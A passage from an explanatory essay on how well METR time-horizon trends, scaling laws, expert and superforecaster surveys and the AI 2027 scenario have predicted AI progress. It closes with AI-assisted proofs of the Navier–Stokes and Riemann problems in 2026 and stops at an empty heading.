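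From early February 2026 to the end of 2027 is about 694 days. With a doubling time of 130.8 days, the horizon would double 5.3 times, growing by a factor of about 40. With the longer doubling time of 196.5 days, it would double 3.5 times, growing by a factor of about 12.

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | End of 2027, slower doubling | End of 2027, faster doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (low) | 61 hours | 210 hours |
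| 12 hours (central) | 139 hours | 475 hours |
| 66 hours (high) | 760 hours | 2,600 hours |

At the faster rate, the central forecast is a horizon of about three months of full-time work, and the full range runs from a week and a half to well over a year. That range covers very different abilities, but the uncertainty looks smaller when expressed in dates. If the horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the date of reaching a given level moves by only about four months at that rate. The whole interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to about 16 months of progress.

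The table also overstates how much we know, because it assumes that one of the two rates will continue. Such a forecast can quickly look wrong. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. METR's result for Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

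Cotra may well have been right, but the measurement alone was weak evidence that progress had sped up. Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after the five-hour model. At the faster doubling time, a five-hour horizon would have grown to about seven and a half hours in that period, which is within the interval for Opus 4.6.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's later study of research at Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. If that is correct, Farmer and Lafond's model doesn't fit, because it assumes that drift stays the same however far the technology has advanced. Better AI would speed up its own improvement by doing the research, which cheaper solar panels cannot do.

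In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. All three are compatible with the past trend, so we can't use the trend to predict which will happen.

### From test tasks to other work

Even an accurate forecast of the horizon applies only to METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR (2026) warned that horizons differ greatly between fields. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for METR's tasks, but horizons for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

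There are also few long tasks. METR's January 2026 set of 228 tasks included 31 long ones, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them. Two months later, METR (2026) noted that no task was over 30 hours long. Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

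In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR horizons with data on AI use inside companies. He estimated the horizons of recent models from their scores on a general index of AI capability. At an 80% success rate, these estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is unsurprising, because METR warns that real work is messier than its tasks. More seriously, Naam found that the gap is widening. If the horizon for real work doubles more slowly than METR's, multiplying METR's trend by a fixed correction won't forecast it well.

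Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new METR results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on judgement than on coding. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who graded them considered none useful.

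### Why a smooth loss can hide a sudden ability

The horizon trend is smooth partly because it combines many tasks. A single ability can appear much more abruptly. Suppose a calculation takes 20 steps and any mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right with independent probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p^20.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
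|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

An improvement from 80% to 98% on each step of a 20-step task looks gradual, but it raises the success rate on the whole task from almost zero to two thirds. A model at 80% per step would more often than not score zero on a test of 50 such tasks. Someone looking only at the test results would see no progress to extrapolate until models could already do the tasks.

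"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, made such jumps a major topic. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On one arithmetic test, versions of the language model GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when scores rose sharply.

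Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) that the jumps usually came from the choice of metric. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gave the correct option the highest probability. When the researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic answers with some correct digits, performance improved smoothly. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing harsh metrics.

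This explains many of the jumps, but they matter in practice, since an invoice with one wrong digit is still wrong. A forecaster may need to predict success on the all-or-nothing metric because that is what people will notice. In the 20-step example, the forecaster can do this by measuring success on single steps in small models, provided they know how many steps the task requires. It is much harder if nobody has worked out what the steps are. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also found tasks where performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous metrics, so the choice of metric may not account for every jump.

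Some forecasts of AI abilities have worked. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. Charlie Snell, Eric Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task to find out how close the models were to learning it. For some tasks, this let the researchers predict whether models trained with up to four times the compute would be able to do them.

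In 2025, "Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks", by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, examined a broader set of existing data on how performance on downstream tasks changes as loss falls. *Downstream* tasks are the things people use a model for, as opposed to predicting the next token. Performance closely fit a simple linear law only 39% of the time. On other tasks, it jumped, got worse, changed direction or showed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely.

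The 39% figure depends on which tasks and models the researchers examined, so it is not a base rate for every future ability. But it is a good reason not to treat a successful forecast of loss as a forecast of any particular skill. Published successes may also make scaling laws look more reliable than they are, because researchers have more reason to publicise one that worked.

### Watching for an ability during training

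Another approach is to look for early signs inside the model after training has started. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried this with *induction*, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Maria Lopez" and later "Maria", a model with this ability will predict "Lopez" next. Before a model can do this, one of its components usually learns to track which token came just before each position. Howe used this component as an early sign of induction.

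The main experiment used 45 very small language models trained on an artificial language. Thirty had the same design and differed only in random details such as their starting values. The other 15 could not acquire the ability, because ten were trained without repeated text and five had only one layer. Including these 15 let researchers count false alarms, which is impossible if every model eventually succeeds.

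The 30 models acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The warning came a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of the run, and the order in which the models triggered it almost exactly matched the order in which they acquired induction. A warning based on loss predicted the order equally well but came only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way. The ten models that never saw repetition and the five with one layer triggered no false alarms.

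Howe then fixed the rule in advance and forecast a 300-step window in which each of ten new models with a different design would acquire the ability. All ten acquired it within their windows. In a test with a new artificial language, nine out of ten did.

The rule failed on a language Howe designed to defeat it, in which tracking the previous token was useful even without repetition. The warning went off in all ten models that could not learn induction. Howe fixed this by also requiring an early improvement in the model's behaviour, which eliminated the false alarms and lengthened the median warning to 1,900 steps.

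Several of Howe's predictions also turned out wrong. The gap of 975 steps was not constant, and halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, more than doubled it. Across 80 models, a better rule was that the ability appears at about 1.19 times the step number of the warning. All five models in a final test fitted the new rule. In a separate experiment on networks that suddenly begin to generalise long after memorising their training data, one promising signal failed on new runs because it had mostly been detecting changes the experimenter had made to the training.

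Reporting these failures makes the successes more believable, but the result covers only one ability in two-layer models. Howe also examined public models with up to about a billion parameters. The early sign came before the ability in all three model families, but there were too few comparable training runs to test the timing properly. Companies have the same difficulty with their largest models, which they may train only once.

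Using the method also requires knowing which component to watch. Researchers had identified the one for induction years earlier, after studying models that already had the ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wide gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. For most abilities that worry safety researchers, nobody knows of a comparable early sign. Howe's method therefore works better for predicting when a model will acquire a familiar ability than for anticipating one that no model has had before.

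### What nobody has put on the chart

People can extend a trend without knowing what will keep it going. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements in AI increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, such as letting models use more compute on intermediate steps before they answer. Someone in 2023 who extended the trend in time horizons could have expected much longer horizons by 2026 without thinking of this technique.

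A trend also needs past measurements. METR could time people on programming tasks because it had already decided that programming mattered and found tasks with clear answers. When it first asked models to design useful tests of AI, it had no earlier scores to extend. The same is true of any ability that nobody has thought to test, or that is too expensive or dangerous to measure. A model could acquire such an ability while every published trend continued as forecast.

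## How well people have forecast AI progress

Since 2016, researchers have asked several groups of people to forecast AI progress and then compared their forecasts with what happened. The groups included AI researchers, economists, members of the public and superforecasters, who had made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Most of the groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. But they did much better on some kinds of question than on others, and a few forecasters expected too much.

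### Dates from AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, emailed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. She asked when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023) compared their median dates with events up to early 2023. The researchers had been too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six others. Their median date for the history essay, 2023, was exactly right.

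Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and mostly different researchers, and this time the forecasts were much less accurate. By early 2023, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the median forecast. For eight of them, the researchers had thought there was less than a 10% chance of it happening so soon. They expected AI to play poker at championship level in 2027, though a program had done so in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years.

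Alexander suspects that many respondents were choosing a distance that sounded reasonable, such as five years for a fairly hard task, whatever year it was. The answers partly support this, since the typical forecast date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. The wording of a question also mattered a lot. In 2016 the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but when Grace asked about every *occupation*, it was 2138.

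The 2016 survey also looks less impressive now than it did in 2023, when it was too early to check its most distant forecasts. Its respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and respondents to a 2022 survey expected it in 2037. AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and the proof found with Claude came in November 2026.

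### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities for four AI results that happened:

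| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Neither group expected the Olympiad result, which had a surprisal of 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts. The experts did better on all four questions.

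Forecasts about climate technology were wrong in the opposite direction, overestimating progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

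Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate technology. This may help explain why the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Expecting slow change is often sensible, but it leads to poor forecasts in a field that is changing quickly.

Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that this is because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat trend extrapolation. These comparisons cover all subjects, so they do not show how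 well extrapolation would have done on the AI questions alone.

### One year ahead

Forecasters did better in a survey about 2025 by AI Digest, a project that explains AI to the public. Its 421 respondents came mostly from posts on X and a newsletter, and were not typical of the public or even of AI researchers. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation.

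| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
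| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rating | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk rating | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk rating | Medium | 40% chance | No result, because OpenAI dropped the category |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
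| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, considering how far the scores rose. The largest miss was on Cybench. Based on the reasons forecasters gave, Epoch AI thinks some didn't extrapolate from earlier scores, while others expected companies to avoid publishing results that might suggest their models were dangerous.

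The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because of luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median from after it was about 10% too high, so combining the two groups cancelled part of the error.

On the three risk ratings that counted, the median probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. It is not very surprising when an event given a 30% chance happens, but the reasoning behind that forecast had a flaw. Many forecasters argued that AI was unlikely to help experts invent a new kind of threat. They gave too little thought to another way of reaching the higher rating, which was to help someone with basic training make a known kind of weapon.

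The revenue forecast was only about half the true figure, partly because it started from OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Many respondents also expected revenue to grow two to three times, when it actually grew 4.8 times. Even starting from the correct figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, their growth estimates would have given at most $19.2 billion.

Some participants also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained the answer, which is close to good calibration. For revenue, only 58% did. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 149 people who gave a valid range for RE-Bench were all forecasting one outcome.

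### Forecasts that events overtook

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its monthly surveys track what experts, superforecasters and the public expect from AI and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute recruited 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, though not all of them answer every survey. In the second survey, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part, and one question was about the Millennium Prize Problems (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

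Several of the panel's forecasts quickly went out of date. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but three different problems between them. The jump was therefore smaller than the percentages suggest, although the score still matched the median forecast for the end of 2030.

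METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, already close to both year-end forecasts (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

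The experts would have done better by extending the recent trend. Their forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 255 days implies a doubling time of about 216 days, longer than METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019. METR had estimated a doubling time of 130.8 days for progress since 2023, which would have given a forecast of 5.8 hours. METR based that estimate on horizons at 50% success, so this calculation assumes that horizons at 80% grow as fast. Todd, a writer on AI and member of the panel, forecast six hours and in October considered this on track.

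LEAP's revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on total economic output or employment by this point.

Superforecasters may even have underestimated how soon AI would match them at forecasting. The institute's summary of a survey published in February 2026 gave 2028 as the median superforecaster's date for AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the full results support a different conclusion from the summary's. By July the institute thought AI had probably matched skilled people on the test (de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*).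 Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found a similar result in a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the lead of ten professional forecasters over the ten best AI systems was too small to distinguish from chance. The 2028 forecast could still be right, because it was about when AI would beat superforecasters, not when it would match them.

### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which companies use AI to speed up AI research and produce superhuman systems by the end of 2027. The group described the story as its most likely single course of events, though its median dates were later.

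The AI Futures Project has graded its AI 2027 scenario by estimating how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. If something that takes ten months in the scenario takes 20 in reality, progress is at 50% of the predicted pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace in 2025 at about 65%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, so the group preferred to average across categories.

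The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue. Time horizons grew either 66% or 104% as fast as predicted, depending on whether one uses the originally published curve, which contained an error, or the one the model should have produced.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). By then, some of the story's predictions had failed. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, as far as they could tell, and a survey measure of public concern about AI had not risen as they predicted. They suspect they chose a poor measure, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier.

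Authors grading their own work have some freedom in what to count, but they published their misses along with their successes. A bigger problem is that the score leaves out developments they never thought of, as it did with the older forecasts.

Three months later, their own forecasting model turned out to have underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Using METR's report on this speedup at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, a level reached five months later in *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had implied less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November (a surprisal of more than 4.6 bits).

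The forecasters' expected dates for advanced AI moved later during 2025. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved them earlier, partly because programming systems had improved faster than they expected. After METR's report, all the forecasters behind the November update thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes other commentators who also moved their forecasts earlier. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them were responding to the same uncertain estimate.

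### Unpredictable progress or the wrong base rate?

One explanation for these results is that AI is inherently hard to predict, and there is some evidence for this. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before, but their advantage on AI questions was only about 70% as large as on questions in general. This may be because AI is harder to predict, but the site's users may also have chosen harder questions about AI or known less about it than about other subjects.

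People have been especially bad at predicting which abilities AI will gain first. In the 2022 survey, the order in which researchers expected AI to reach the milestones had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. In both surveys, researchers expected beating the best human players at the video game *Angry Birds* to be one of the earliest successes, but AI had still not done it by 2023.

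But unpredictability does not explain why most errors about what AI could do were underestimates. The five milestones ChatGPT reached at once should count as a single surprise, but forecasters went on to underestimate the Olympiad result in 2025 and the time horizons of 2026.

The other explanation is that people started from the wrong base rates. Superforecasters earned their reputations mainly on geopolitical questions, where expecting little change is usually wise. Scores on an AI benchmark may rise from almost nothing to near the maximum in two years, so the history of other benchmarks is a better guide. Todd traces his own errors to similar causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a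 benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. This pattern holds only while scores are low, because they can't exceed 100%.

The base-rate explanation fits best where people had a trend and didn't use it, as with Cybench and the time horizons. It fits revenue less well, because many people who extended the trend still forecast far too little. *AI 2027* also could not have used a better base rate to predict exactly when AI would start to speed up its own development.

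Optimists have been wrong too. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were usually a little too optimistic, and that things they expected within six months took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known public predictions, five of which had been settled by September 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are too few to estimate a hit rate, and the site deliberately collects the boldest claims, but these results show why it would be a mistake to correct every forecast by predicting faster progress.

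### Who took part

Respondents to AI Digest's survey had an easier task than forecasters in the 2022 tournament. They were looking only one year ahead, they had seen ChatGPT, and about two thirds of them had seen the results from o3. Both these advantages and their unusual confidence about AI may help explain their good benchmark forecasts.

FrontierMath offers a better comparison, because both AI Digest and LEAP participants forecast scores on it. The median AI Digest participant expected 40% by the end of 2025. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most of the panel. LEAP's forecasts should have been higher than AI Digest's, because its panel had more recent information and was forecasting a year further ahead, so recruitment probably explains part of the difference. By September 2026, the best score was 94%.

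In the AI Digest survey, however, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores slightly less accurately than people who expected them later, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far away, because they consider benchmarks a poor measure of progress towards it. The AI Futures Project staff who shared their names finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, but two of them did worst on RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress.

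Superforecasters were much more sceptical about AI than experts in 2022, but this difference has also changed. By spring 2026 the median superforecaster on LEAP expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Over nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. They could evidently correct their earlier scepticism, although it took several years of results.

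### Near-term accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament's organisers hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose views on human extinction and other distant risks to trust more. They compared participants' scores on the 38 resolved questions, which covered the previous three years, with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

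One possible reason is that forecasting a benchmark score requires different knowledge from judging whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so skill at one may not carry over to the other. Another is that with only 38 questions, many unrelated to AI, it is hard to tell good forecasters from lucky ones, and this could hide a real connection. Either way, neither the superforecasters nor the experts who did better on AI can use their record on these questions to support their views on extinction.

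The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that we have artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI as capable as people across most intellectual work. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

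## A test case: AI and the Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. By then, several groups of forecasters had also estimated whether and when AI would solve another, and in 2026 AI systems solved two. This is an unusually good test case because the problems have exact statements, the forecasters gave numbers, and one forecaster published his reasons before anyone knew the outcome.

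### What forecasters expected

The LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. For 2030, the median expert gave 20.4% and the median superforecaster 20.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. For 2040, the median expert gave 60%, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

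Metaculus users answered differently worded questions. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) is about whether AI will solve the next problem, whenever that happens. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) is stricter, because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result.

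| Forecast | What has to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert, 2025 | AI solves a problem or substantially assists | 20.4% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | AI solves the next problem, at any date | 38% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Anyone solves the next problem | Median date September 2031 |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | AI solves a problem independently and a journal publishes it | Median date June 2035 |

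The first three rows agree better than they seem to. If there was a 50% chance of a solution by September 2031, and a 38% chance that AI would be responsible whatever the date, the chance of an AI solution by then was 0.5 × 0.38, or 19%. Only 20 people had answered the stricter question, so its median is less reliable.

The panel's odds are easier to compare with events as a yearly rate. From the survey to the end of 2030 was about five and a half years. If the chance was the same each year, a total of 20.4% implies

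1 − (1 − 0.204)^(1/5.5) = 4.1% a year.

To reach 60% by 2040, the rate in the 2030s would have to be just under 7%. So the median expert expected AI to improve at this gradually.

### How one superforecaster reached 40%

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained his answers to the Forecasting Research Institute. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

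Mayland found "substantially assist" vague, although the institute had specified that five specialists would have to agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. He took "solve" to mean that the Clay Institute had recognised the solution, which it does only after a suitable outlet has published it, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. He put the chance of recognition by the end of 2027 close to zero, because it would have required a solution by the end of 2025.

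Next he looked for a base rate. One solution in the 25 years since 2000 is 4% a year, or about 20% over five and a half years. That is almost exactly the panel's median, even though the panel's question also required help from AI. Mayland rejected this base rate because the problems are much older than the prize, about 100 years on average. Seven problems at 100 years each give one solution in 700 problem-years. With six problems left, the rate is 6/700, or 0.9% a year, which gives less than 5% by 2030. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but their answers differ by a factor of four, and neither accounts for AI.

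AI's scores on mathematical benchmarks didn't settle the matter for him. The hardest questions on FrontierMath are closer to research than Olympiad problems are, but a Millennium Prize Problem takes sustained thought over a very long time. He also tried not to rely on his own sense of difficulty because, according to Moravec's paradox, tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and vice versa.

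A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland's forecast most. In early 2025 Hassabis said that his company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems, and later press reports suggested that he meant the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. Mayland had to decide whether the remark was hype, and he gave it considerable weight. He was surprised that the panel's median was so much lower than his own figure, and suggested that some panellists might not have seen the remark or that the Clay Institute's rules had lowered their forecasts.

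The remark may also explain why his numbers, oddly, imply a yearly rate that falls over time. Going from 2% to 40% in three years implies a rate of about 15% a year for 2028 to 2030, but going from 40% to 80% in the next ten implies only about 10%. The higher early rate makes sense if Hassabis was right, because a solution in mid-2026 could earn recognition from mid-2028.

Finally, Mayland imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. He thought he was more likely to have underestimated progress than overestimated it. A forecaster who believes this should check that the stated probability already accounts for it, since a consistent forecaster can't expect to revise upwards on average.

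### Two proofs in eleven weeks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u of a fluid changes:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here p is pressure, Δu represents internal friction and f is any outside force. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop, in finite time, a *singularity*, a point where the solution breaks down.

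On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a singularity can form. As The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes it, a smooth force sets a resting fluid moving, and a vortex spirals inward, spinning faster as its core shrinks. The difficulty was keeping the force smooth. According to *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), by mathematicians at Fudan University, OpenAI's construction starts from a singular flow symmetrical about an axis, then adds oscillations that turn the singular part of the stress into a smooth force.

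OpenAI had started work only a week earlier, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the problems. It set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained. According to the company's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and another model then took 17 hours to write and check it in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. As many as 10,000 agents worked at once.

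The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and OpenAI's proof settles two of them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that both include an outside force driving the fluid, whereas most people who talk about the problem mean the versions without one. An answer to either kind can qualify for the prize, but a forecaster who meant the unforced equations could fairly say that their problem is still open.

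The second proof came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the argument adapts Stepanov's method, which was used to prove a similar statement about curves and relies on polynomials that have the same zero many times over. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating one with a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that carry functions from one group of symmetries to another.

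Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of uncommented Lean code. He and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he decided not to release it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

A small program called a kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against fixed logical rules, so nobody needs to understand the proof to check it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written kernel also accepted the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, with a more readable edition of 300,000. The original was therefore long partly because of how Alpöge and Claude wrote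 it, and people may be able to read a later version. Rubinstein's guide for mathematicians, a 265-page draft written with AI, still left 13 steps as unproved assumptions on 22 November.

### The proof and the prize

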